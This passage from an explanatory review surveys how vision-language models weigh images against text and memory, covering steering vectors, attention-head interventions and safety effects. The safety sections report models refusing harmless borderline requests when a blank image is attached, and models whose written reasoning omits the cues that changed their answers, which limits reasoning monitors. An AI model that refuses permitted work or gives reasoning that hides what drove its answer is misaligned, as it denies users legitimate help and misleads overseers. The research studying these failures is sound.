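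The researchers then automated the search for prompts. A language model wrote a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and used them to write a better one. In the two models they tried, the prompts found this way produced more texture answers than the handwritten ones and about as many shape answers. Prompts moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. But the search used the same pictures that produced the final scores, so the prompts it found might work less well on new pictures.

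People don't fully follow such instructions either, as their shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%. Gavrikov and colleagues see a similarity to their models, and the two ranges are close in percentage points (26 and 23) but far apart in odds. People went from 24 shape answers for every texture answer to about 2.3, a tenfold change, while the models ranged from about 2.6 to just under 1, less than a threefold change.

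Prompts had a smaller effect on whether models relied on low or high frequencies in an image. The researchers made 1,200 pictures that combined the low frequencies of one photograph, which carry its broad light and dark areas, with the high frequencies of another, which carry its edges and fine detail. With the best prompts from the search, the share of low-frequency answers ranged from 32.9% to 38.6% in InternVL-Chat 1.1 and from 48.7% to 54.5% in LLaVA-NeXT 7B. In each model, only one of the two shifts from the neutral prompt was statistically significant.

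These are all averages, and an average can change a lot even when the model doesn't follow the prompt in many individual cases. Suppose a model names either the shape or the texture in every picture, and its shape bias is 49% under a texture prompt and 72% under a shape prompt. It then follows the texture prompt on 51% of pictures and the shape prompt on 72%, but the share on which it follows both could be anything from 23% to 51%.

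### The same picture with opposite instructions

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model can switch between relying on an image and relying on common knowledge when instructed. Its WhatIfVis benchmark contains 3,049 images that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The model answers the same question about each image twice, once with the instruction to consider only the image and once with the instruction to ignore it. For the Eiffel Tower image, it passes only if it favours "desert" the first time and "cityscape" the second. Pair accuracy is the share of items the model passes. In the main results, the favoured answer is whichever of the two candidates the model gives the higher probability.

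Choosing at random would give a pair accuracy of 25%. Six small open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026, averaged only 14.7%. They did worse than chance because a model that disregards the instruction favours the same answer both times and always fails. The six favoured the picture's answer 45.7% of the time when they should have used the image, and the usual answer 68.9% of the time when they should have ignored it. The share of items on which they were right exactly once, and so didn't change their answer, is

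45.7 + 68.9 − 2 × 14.7 = 85.2%

The models tended to keep the answer from the picture on questions about colour and size, and the answer from memory on questions about counts, weights and surroundings. A general instruction to trust images more would therefore fix some of these errors and worsen others.

The same models followed instructions better when a sentence stated the odd fact instead of an image showing it. Pair accuracy rose to 43.4%, almost entirely because the models used the evidence more often when asked to (73.9% of the time with a sentence, compared with 45.7% with an image). When told to ignore the evidence, they did so about as well with a sentence as with an image. The comparison favours text because the sentence states the answer, whereas the model has to work it out from the image.

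To check whether the models had lost the visual evidence, Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the vectors at the image positions in a model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, then tested it on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. All three models they examined had scored close to zero on this set. Human annotators found the wrong number of legs in 93.4% to 97.8% of the redrawn pictures.

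This is better evidence than the linear probe described earlier, which was trained on labelled pictures of extra legs. The generator had never been trained on an animal with an extra leg, so it must have got the leg from the model's vectors. But if those vectors preserve the layout of the picture, the generator can redraw five legs without any part of the network having counted them. Li and colleagues conclude that these models encode the evidence but fail to use it. For counting, that failure may include never working out the number, which is a different problem from working it out but answering from memory.

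### Finding and using a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in a network's internal vectors that changes its behaviour in a particular way. To find where to apply one, Li and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model twice on the same image and question, once with an instruction to use the image and once with an instruction to ignore it, and copied part of the internal state at one layer from one run into the other. If copying from the "use the image" run into the "ignore the image" run changes the answer from "cityscape" to "desert", the copied state must carry something that affects the choice.

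The original models obeyed both instructions too rarely for this comparison, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on 1,136 examples, mostly of things in unusual surroundings. In all six fine-tuned models, patching pointed to a limited band of layers in the middle or upper part of the network. Fine-tuning may have shifted or strengthened this mechanism, so the band could differ somewhat in the original models.

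They then trained a direction u, of length 1, at the last layer of the band. They adjusted u until swapping only the part of the internal vector that lies along it was enough to switch the answer. If h is the internal vector at the last position of the prompt, steering sets that part to a fixed number c and leaves the rest alone:

h_new = h − (u · h)u + cu

In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4), u = (1, 0) and c = −2, then h_new = (−2, 4). One value of c pushes the model towards the picture and another towards memory. The researchers applied this change to the original models, with no instruction in the prompt. The table gives the averages for six models.

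| Method | Uses the image when it should | Ignores the image when it should | Both (pair accuracy) | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with instructions | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% | 85.2% |
| Original model, steered without instructions | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% | 56.9% |
| Fine-tuned model, with instructions | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 45.5% |

Steering in a random direction gave a pair accuracy of 5.9%, so the gain from steering depends on finding the right direction. When the model had to write both answers exactly, the three scores in the table fell to 8.2%, 17.9% and 35.9%. Some answers failed only because of their wording, such as "emerald" instead of "green".

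Only the fine-tuned models became better at following users' instructions. With steering, the experimenter chose c for each run, so the model had no instruction to follow. A developer could use the vector to make a medical system rely on scans, for example. To let users choose the cue for each question, the developer would also need a way to convert their instructions into a value of c.

There is a simpler way to get a steering vector. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model*, a different group from the one that proposed the balance point, worked with photographs and passages that contradict them. Their method has five steps:

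1. Give the model a photograph, a contradicting passage and a question, with an instruction to follow the passage. Record the internal vector at the last word of the input.
2. Repeat with an instruction to follow the photograph.
3. Subtract the photograph vector from the passage vector, and average the differences over many questions.
4. Lengthen this average until it is about as long as the model's ordinary vectors at that layer.
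5. Add the result at every position while the model answers, to push it towards text, or subtract it to push it towards the image.

The vector therefore exaggerates the change that the instruction already makes inside the network. If the ordinary vectors have a length of 100 and the average difference has a length of 5, step 4 multiplies the difference by 20, which is a large change. In early trials, Zhang and colleagues found that too large a multiplier produced repetitive, meaningless text.

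On MC², their benchmark of 2,000 such conflicts, Qwen2-VL followed the image 15.3% of the time by default, 32.3% with an instruction and 48.1% with the vector. Qwen2.5-VL followed the text 35.4% of the time by default, 37.7% with an instruction and 63.6% with the vector. However, putting a few worked examples in the prompt did almost as well as the vector for text, at 63.1%. These are again shifts in the average, because the researchers steered each model in only one direction.

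The vector had some practical benefits. When questions about an image came with a false description, steering Qwen2-VL towards the image raised its accuracy from 6.0% to 18.4%. On a milder set, where the description was merely inaccurate, steering raised accuracy from 27.6% to 34.2%, about as much as an ordinary instruction did. Steering Qwen2.5-VL towards text slightly improved its translations between English and Turkish, where the picture can lead a model to add details that the sentence doesn't contain.

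### Redirecting attention

Pan and colleagues patched individual attention heads. They ran each question with the image alone, with the text alone and with both in conflict. In the conflict run, they measured the margin

Δ = log P(image's answer) − log P(text's answer)

They then replaced one head's output with its output from the image-only run and recorded how far Δ rose. They did the same with its output from the text-only run and recorded how far Δ fell. A head's score is the smaller of the two effects, or zero if either replacement moves Δ in the wrong direction. If the replacements raise Δ by 0.6 and lower it by 0.2, the head scores 0.2. Ten questions were enough to pick out 30 of the more than 1,000 heads. Pan and colleagues call these 30 arbitration heads.

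To make the model rely on one input, they change how much attention these heads give to each position. They add an offset to the attention score of every position in the chosen input, and subtract it from the score of every position in the other, before the softmax turns scores into weights. The offset for the strongest head is 30, which multiplies the chosen input's weight, relative to the other's, by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. The strongest heads therefore give almost no weight to the other input, although the rest of the network still receives it.

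The table compares this method with a written instruction on MC². The "alone" columns show each model's accuracy when it receives only the trusted input.

| Model | Image: instruction | Image: heads | Image alone | Text: instruction | Text: heads | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.10% | 79.50% | 85.40% | 64.60% | 86.75% | 87.85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.75% | 59.80% | 84.35% | 68.70% | 80.60% | 87.30% |
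| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 38.80% | 60.95% | 86.80% | 57.75% | 84.50% | 87.05% |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.90% | 51.70% | 82.50% | 68.40% | 86.00% | 85.80% |

For Qwen3-VL, these averages are high enough to show control over individual cases. It gives the image's answer on 79.5% of questions under one setting and the text's answer on 86.75% under the other, so it must switch correctly on at least 66% of them. With written instructions, it can't have switched correctly on more than 61%. For InternVL3 with the heads method, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 38%.

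The choice of heads also matters. Applying the same offsets to 30 random heads left Qwen3-VL's use of the image almost unchanged, at 47.50% compared with 47.25% by default. Applying them to every head gave 77.10%, so changing the other thousand or so heads brought no further benefit.

When the image is the trusted input, deleting the text would work better than any of these methods, by 6 to 31 points. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong alternative. The reason to keep both inputs is that they usually agree, and each then helps the model interpret the other. Qwen3-VL was right 94.5% of the time with an image and matching text, compared with 85.4% with the image alone.

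They therefore built a version that intervenes more strongly when the inputs seem to conflict. It runs the model on each input separately and compares the most likely words from each run. On the 200 pairs used to set the threshold, this check flagged 83% of the conflicts but also wrongly flagged 26% of the matching pairs. On a mixture of conflicting and matching pairs, the adaptive version kept most of the benefit of having both inputs. The extra runs also require more computation.

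Strong interventions can make a model give answers that match neither the image nor the text. When Pan and colleagues used the method of Zhang and colleagues to steer InternVL3-8B towards the image, answers that matched the text fell from 57% to 15%, but answers that matched the image stayed at 30%. The share that matched neither rose from 13% to over half. Intervening on the arbitration heads instead raised it only to 24%. Pan and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, though, and the method of Zhang and colleagues might have done better with other settings.

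### Making the order of the inputs matter less

Lee and colleagues found that many models follow whichever passage comes last. They instead wanted a model to treat a passage the same whether it arrives as text or as an image, in either order, and looked for remedies that would achieve this. The table shows the image-over-text gap, where zero means no preference, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConflictQA before and after each remedy. The starting values differ because the researchers ran some tests on different subsets or with different software.

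| Remedy | Image then text | Text then image | Difference between the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to consider both sources | −69 → −18 | 74 → 46 | 143 → 63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −69 → −67 | 74 → 52 | 143 → 119 |
| Preference optimisation | −69 → −88 | 68 → 66 | 137 → 154 |
| Steering towards text, strongest setting | −39 → −87 | 78 → 60 | 116 → 147 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helped moderately and the other remedies were mostly ineffective. By their own figures, however, prompting brought both gaps in this model closer to zero than fine-tuning did. They reject prompting mainly because of GPT-5.4, where the gaps rose from 2 and 63 to 71 and 80. GPT-5.4 then preferred images much more strongly, but the order of the inputs hardly affected that preference. Prompting therefore reduced the effect of order in both models, though nobody could have predicted which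 form GPT-5.4 would end up favouring.

The steering result doesn't contradict the successes of Zhang and colleagues or Pan and colleagues. Lee and colleagues built their vectors to push the model towards text, and at the strongest setting the vectors did so whether the text or the image came last. When the text came last, the model already favoured it, so this worsened the imbalance. The more serious problem is that steering had the least effect when the image came last, which is where it was needed. The gap fell by only 18 points, and the model still strongly favoured the image.

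Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Here, the rejected reply always came from a misleading image, and the model moved away from images in both orders. The fine-tuned model was more selective. It still followed 83.3% of misleading passages shown as images, down from 92.9%, but it followed reliable ones slightly more often, at 83.9% compared with 80.4%.

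### Training data that makes every input necessary

The two fine-tuning experiments used different data. Li and colleagues paired the same image and question with opposite instructions and opposite answers. The instruction therefore supplied information found nowhere else in the input, exactly one bit if the two instructions were equally common. The model also needed the image whenever the instruction was to use it. Researchers recommend the same remedy for robots that ignore instructions, which is to add more scenes in which only the instruction identifies the task.

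Most of the training examples in the study by Lee and colleagues contained one misleading passage, shown as an image, and the right answer was always the original fact. A model could learn to give that answer without using the image. The trained model made better use of reliable images, which suggests that it didn't simply learn to ignore images, but these examples gave it little reason to compare sources. With only one passage each, they also couldn't teach it that the order of passages is irrelevant.

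The paired data produced the larger improvement, but the two studies used different tests and mostly different models, so this doesn't show that the data caused it. A fair comparison would fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same images, one with both instructions and the other with only the instruction to use the image. Neither study changed the data used in pretraining, when the encoder and language model develop most of their tendencies.

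Paired data also avoids a problem with the SpuriVerse fine-tuning described earlier, where a model could have improved just by rejecting the obvious option. In WhatIfVis, the obvious answer is right under one instruction and wrong under the other, so a model that always rejected it would score zero on pair accuracy.

What the models learned carried over to some new questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on the category that includes unusual surroundings, yet pair accuracy on colour also approached 80%. Accuracy on counting rose from almost zero but stayed well below that level, and accuracy on weight barely improved. In the weight questions, the model has to infer which of two objects, such as a pencil and a basketball, is heavier from the tilt of a balance scale. The 52.7% average includes the category used in training, so it somewhat overstates how well the skill transferred.

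The arbitration heads also transferred to other benchmarks. Pan and colleagues chose them using ten questions from MC² and then used the same heads on three other benchmarks. With simple coloured shapes, Qwen3-VL followed whichever input the researchers selected 100% of the time. When pictures conflicted with a written riddle, its use of the image rose from 20.1% to 46.9%. On questions with contradictory text meant to cause errors, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.2%, about the same as when it was asked to reason step by step (69.1%).

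All of these new conflicts resemble the old ones. WhatIfVis always sets an image against memory, and the arbitration tests always use an image and text. Neither group tried its method on the other's kind of conflict. In these tests, one source is also supposed to determine the whole answer. Suppose a photograph shows the right building but has the wrong date printed on it, and the caption has the right date but names the wrong building. To say what stood there and when, the model has to rely on the photograph for the building and the caption for the date, and one setting for the whole question can't make it do that.

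## What do combined biases change for safety?

Cue preferences matter for safety because a model that behaves well on a text request may behave differently when the request includes an image. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found such differences in refusals and in models' written reasoning. Adding an image made some models more cautious, so not all of these differences increase risk.

The argument for concern has three steps:

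1. Developers test the components, or the types of input, separately.
2. Joining the components changes which cue determines the answer.
3. A property that holds for one component or one type of input may therefore not hold for the whole system.

The conclusion is only that a good test result doesn't automatically carry over to a combined model. It doesn't imply that combined models are unsafe. The second step is only sometimes true, since the models of 2023 and 2024 mostly kept their encoders' shape bias. But reversing the order of two conflicting passages can change which one a model follows, and a few such cases are enough to support a conclusion about what may fail.

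### Do developers test each input separately?

The first step is too strong if taken literally, because developers do test complete models with images. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on Image input safety evaluation set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores between 93.9% and 99.8% for three GPT-5 models across six categories of harm. These scores don't show whether the same models would do better or worse with text alone.

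Comparing text and image scores doesn't settle that either. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that flags harmful prompts. The model scored 0.90 and 0.71 on two benchmarks with images and 0.86 on one with text, where 1 is perfect. The two image scores are further apart than either is from the text score, so the choice of benchmark seems to matter at least as much as the type of input. Anthropic's summary of its safety tests on Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, compares single requests with longer conversations, and the claude.ai product with direct access to the model, but neither comparison would reveal an effect of images.

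A better test keeps the request the same and changes only the image. Even then, testing each input alone can miss risks that come from the combination. The question "How much of this should I drink?" and a photograph of a bottle of bleach are each harmless alone, but together they call for a warning. In the *EviSafe* (2026) benchmark, GPT-5.4 labels each item's text and image separately as safe or unsafe, then states what changes when they are combined. The 11 models tested had different strengths depending on whether the researchers scored the safety of the final answer or the model's ability to find the evidence behind it, so a safe answer is weak evidence that a model understood the risk.

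### Does refusal learned from text extend to images?

Harmful images are harder to collect than harmful text, so vision-language models typically get their safety training through the language model, with little added for images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested how far this training extends to images. They built a steering vector from text alone, using the average difference between refused and accepted requests. They then gave three models safe and unsafe images and amplified the part of each internal vector that lay along this refusal direction. At most layers, the models refused more of the unsafe images than the safe ones, so a direction learned from text carries some information about harmful images.

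It also caused many false alarms. At one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe images. D'Incà and colleagues found that images, safe or not, lie towards refusal in the model's internal space. To correct for this, they subtracted the average vector for plain, randomly coloured images. Suppose a safe photograph scores 7 along the refusal direction, an unsafe one 11 and a plain coloured image 8. Both photographs lean towards refusal at first, but subtracting 8 leaves scores of −1 and 3, so only the unsafe one still does. The correction separated safe from unsafe images better in all three models.

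This is good evidence that the models process harmful text and harmful images in partly the same way. As with other tests of complete models, it doesn't show that the shared part came from the original language model.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that explicitly harmful text reliably triggered refusal, while risky combinations of image and text often didn't. Adding a direction taken from the harmful text made refusal of those combinations more likely. The models seem to have a working refusal mechanism that some inputs fail to activate.

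Lee and colleagues also found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the form of the input. The form of the requested output matters too. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests that differed only in the kind of output requested. Averaged over five models, refusal rates for the two versions differed by 31 to 59 percentage points, depending on the subject. Safety instructions didn't close the gap, but fine-tuning narrowed it.

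Adding vision doesn't have to reduce safety permanently. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that safety fell in Gemma 3, the first generation to accept images, and recovered in Gemma 4, which also accepts them. Vision may have caused the fall, but this is only a hypothesis.

### A blank image can cause a refusal

An image can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmless requests with and without a blank white image. "Borderline" requests were harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as privacy, violence or self-harm. The table shows the share of 100 requests that each model refused, first without the image and then with it.

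| Model | Neutral requests | Borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

Three of the four models refused far more of the borderline requests when the blank image was included. Telling them to ignore the image reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points. The company's own filters can't fully explain the increase, because Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose about 30 points when the researchers ran it themselves with no filter. Three other open models showed no such increase.

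*CSR-Bench* reports the opposite result, that adding an image made models more willing to commit to a biased answer. Adding an image evidently doesn't change every safety behaviour in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues consider whether some extra caution is reasonable because people may attach images more often to risky requests. They reply that such caution shouldn't depend on which uninformative image is attached, yet refusals varied with the image's colour and size. This argument is good but not conclusive, because hardly anyone attaches an empty white picture to a question about privacy. A model might treat it as a sign of a test or an attack, and some kinds of empty picture may look more suspicious than others. The researchers didn't test ordinary photographs, so we don't know how often real users would encounter this problem.

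The extra caution has some benefit. On a matching set of harmful requests, the blank image lowered the success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points. But even models with little room to become safer could refuse many more harmless requests. One open model complied with only 2% of harmful requests without an image, yet adding the image raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by 29 percentage points.

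The finding that images in general lie towards refusal could explain these results, but the two studies don't fully agree. Gemma 3 leaned most strongly towards refusal in D'Incà and colleagues' study, but the blank image raised its refusals by only 7 points in the other. The studies used different sizes of Gemma 3, so measuring both effects in the same model would be a fairer check.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

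Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs that something irrelevant affected the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested whether the reasoning of 12 vision-language models mentioned such influences.

The researchers asked models 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, with the same cue pointing to the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. The text cues were a hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a written hint, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right position of the objects. The researchers kept only cues that significantly changed a model's accuracy. When a model switched its answer to follow the cue, they used GPT-4.1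 to classify whether its reasoning gave the cue as a reason, mentioned but dismissed it, or left it out.

Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, mentioned relying on cues much more often than the others, whose rate was close to zero. Even these models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thicker box or the position of the objects. Some mentions may be missing because the written reasoning of o4-mini and Gemini is only partly visible. OpenAI provides a summary, and the researchers had to ask Gemini to write its reasoning in the answer.

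The type of input doesn't fully explain the difference. When models classified waterbirds and landbirds, some photographed in the wrong surroundings, they cited the background as a reason at rates from 0.41 to 0.94, although the background is an image cue. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, no model cited gender at a rate above 0.01. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention cues that seem reasonable to rely on. That is plausible, but models may also have cited gender less often because it changed fewer of their answers. For o4-mini, the gap between photographs that fitted the pattern and those that didn't was 7 points for hair and 11 for birds. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it was 3 points for hair and 59 for birds.

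In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor instead. They gave models math problems contained entirely in an image, along with a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. Another model, the monitor, then read the reasoning. When the monitor was told there might be a hint, it did better with models trained to reason, because they often mentioned the hint. When it had to judge only whether the answer came from text or image, it did worse with those models, because their long explanations looked like real visual reasoning.

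This is a serious limitation, because someone monitoring a deployed system usually doesn't know which cue to look for. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also moved the hints into the image, where most had about the same influence and were about as easy to detect. This suggests that how explicit a cue is matters more than where it appears.

A model may mention a biasing cue and still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of shapes in 50 pictures that it had already answered correctly. Marks on the image endorsing a wrong option led it to choose that option 44 times, and in 40 of those cases it didn't mention the marks. Adding a text hint for the same option raised the errors to 49, but only six were silent. A monitor that counted only silent errors would therefore record a drop from 40 to six, even though the model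 made more errors overall.

Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text hint, so checking only whether a model named any cue would miss its failure to mention the marks. The model may not have detected the marks, or it may have used them without reporting them. On 40 matched pictures, asking the model for evidence and cues before its answer reduced silent errors from six to zero, but it still made 39 errors.

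The newer commercial models in the study gave mixed results in small tests. On one task, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues to a wrong answer in 19 of 22 cases and mentioned them in none of those 19. On another task, it followed them in none of 48 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned a cue every time. These results vary too much to give a general rate, but they show that in 2026 a model can still follow cues to a wrong answer without mentioning them.

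An image unrelated to the task can influence a model's answer. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a programming problem with two equally valid solutions, a loop and recursion (a function that calls itself). Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always used a loop. When shown a picture of a red heart and told to look at it, both always used recursion. Even without that instruction, some symbols raised GPT-5.4's use of recursion by as much as 50 points, and the model never mentioned the picture in its reasoning.

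The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro warrants more caution. Tartaglini and colleagues report that 71.5% of its reasoning dismissed symbols that were influencing it. They counted a symbol as influential if it changed how often Gemini used recursion by at least 10 percentage points. With 20 attempts per symbol and a normal rate of 40%, about half of symbols with no influence would pass that threshold by chance. Gemini may therefore have been right to dismiss the symbol in many of the reported cases.

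A model's failure to mention an image is poor evidence that the image had no effect. Removing or changing the image and asking again is a more direct check, and it is how all of these studies found the influence. This check requires extra runs, and it works only if the person monitoring the model thinks to change the cue that matters.

### When the evidence disagrees in practice

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the passages they find. Lee and colleagues tested whether the form of the right passage affects the answer, using 170 questions with known source passages. They gave the model the right passage as text or as an image of the text, either alone or among nine irrelevant passages, and measured how closely the wording of its answer matched a reference answer.

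When the right passage was in the middle, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.59 points higher if that passage was an image rather than text. Lee and colleagues suggest presenting important passages as images to stop models from overlooking them. But the nine irrelevant passages were always text, so the right one may have stood out because it was the only image. A search system also can't identify the right passage in advance, so it couldn't convert only that one to an image. Repeating the test with the right passage as text and the other nine as images would show whether images help or whether the benefit comes from being in a different format from the rest.

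In medicine, a scan may contradict the report that comes with it, perhaps because someone attached another patient's report. Following the text can be sensible, but in a case like this it could be dangerous. The results on retrieved passages don't predict what a model would do with a scan and a report, since they cover only text and pictures of text.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, each with a report stating whether there is a fracture, and 1% of the reports are wrong. A model reads the scans correctly 85% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they make the trade-off clear:

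- If the model always follows the report, it makes 100 errors.
- If it always follows the scan, it makes 1,500 errors.
- If it raises an alarm whenever its own reading differs from the report, it catches 85 of the 100 wrong reports but also raises 1,485 false alarms.

The model gives the most accurate answers by following the report, which supports the objection that a preference for text is often right because text is often more reliable. But if the hospital uses the model to check reports, a model that follows them is useless, because it catches no errors and its agreement isn't a second opinion. Flagging every report that conflicts with the model's reading of the scan isn't much better at this accuracy, because only about one in 18 alarms would be real. If the model read 99% of scans correctly, half would be real. Making the model trust images more therefore doesn't remove the need to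 make it better at reading them.

Conflicts that are common in laboratories may well be rare in practice, though none of these experiments measured how often they occur in real use. In the same example, a 1% conflict rate would make a model's preference nearly irrelevant to its average accuracy, but 100 patients would still have a wrong report. Rarity is also less reassuring if someone can create the conflict on purpose. The blank image increased refusals without contradicting anything, so not every problem depends on a conflict.

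A third objection is that many cue preferences are harmless. In the red heart example, both programming solutions were correct, so the user lost nothing. But whether a preference is harmless depends on the task as well as the cue. If one solution had been too slow for the user's data, the same influence would have caused a fault. In the test with coloured shapes, marks on the image turned right answers into wrong ones. Safety testing should therefore concentrate on tasks where following the wrong cue makes the outcome unacceptable, and there is little reason to remove every preference a model has.
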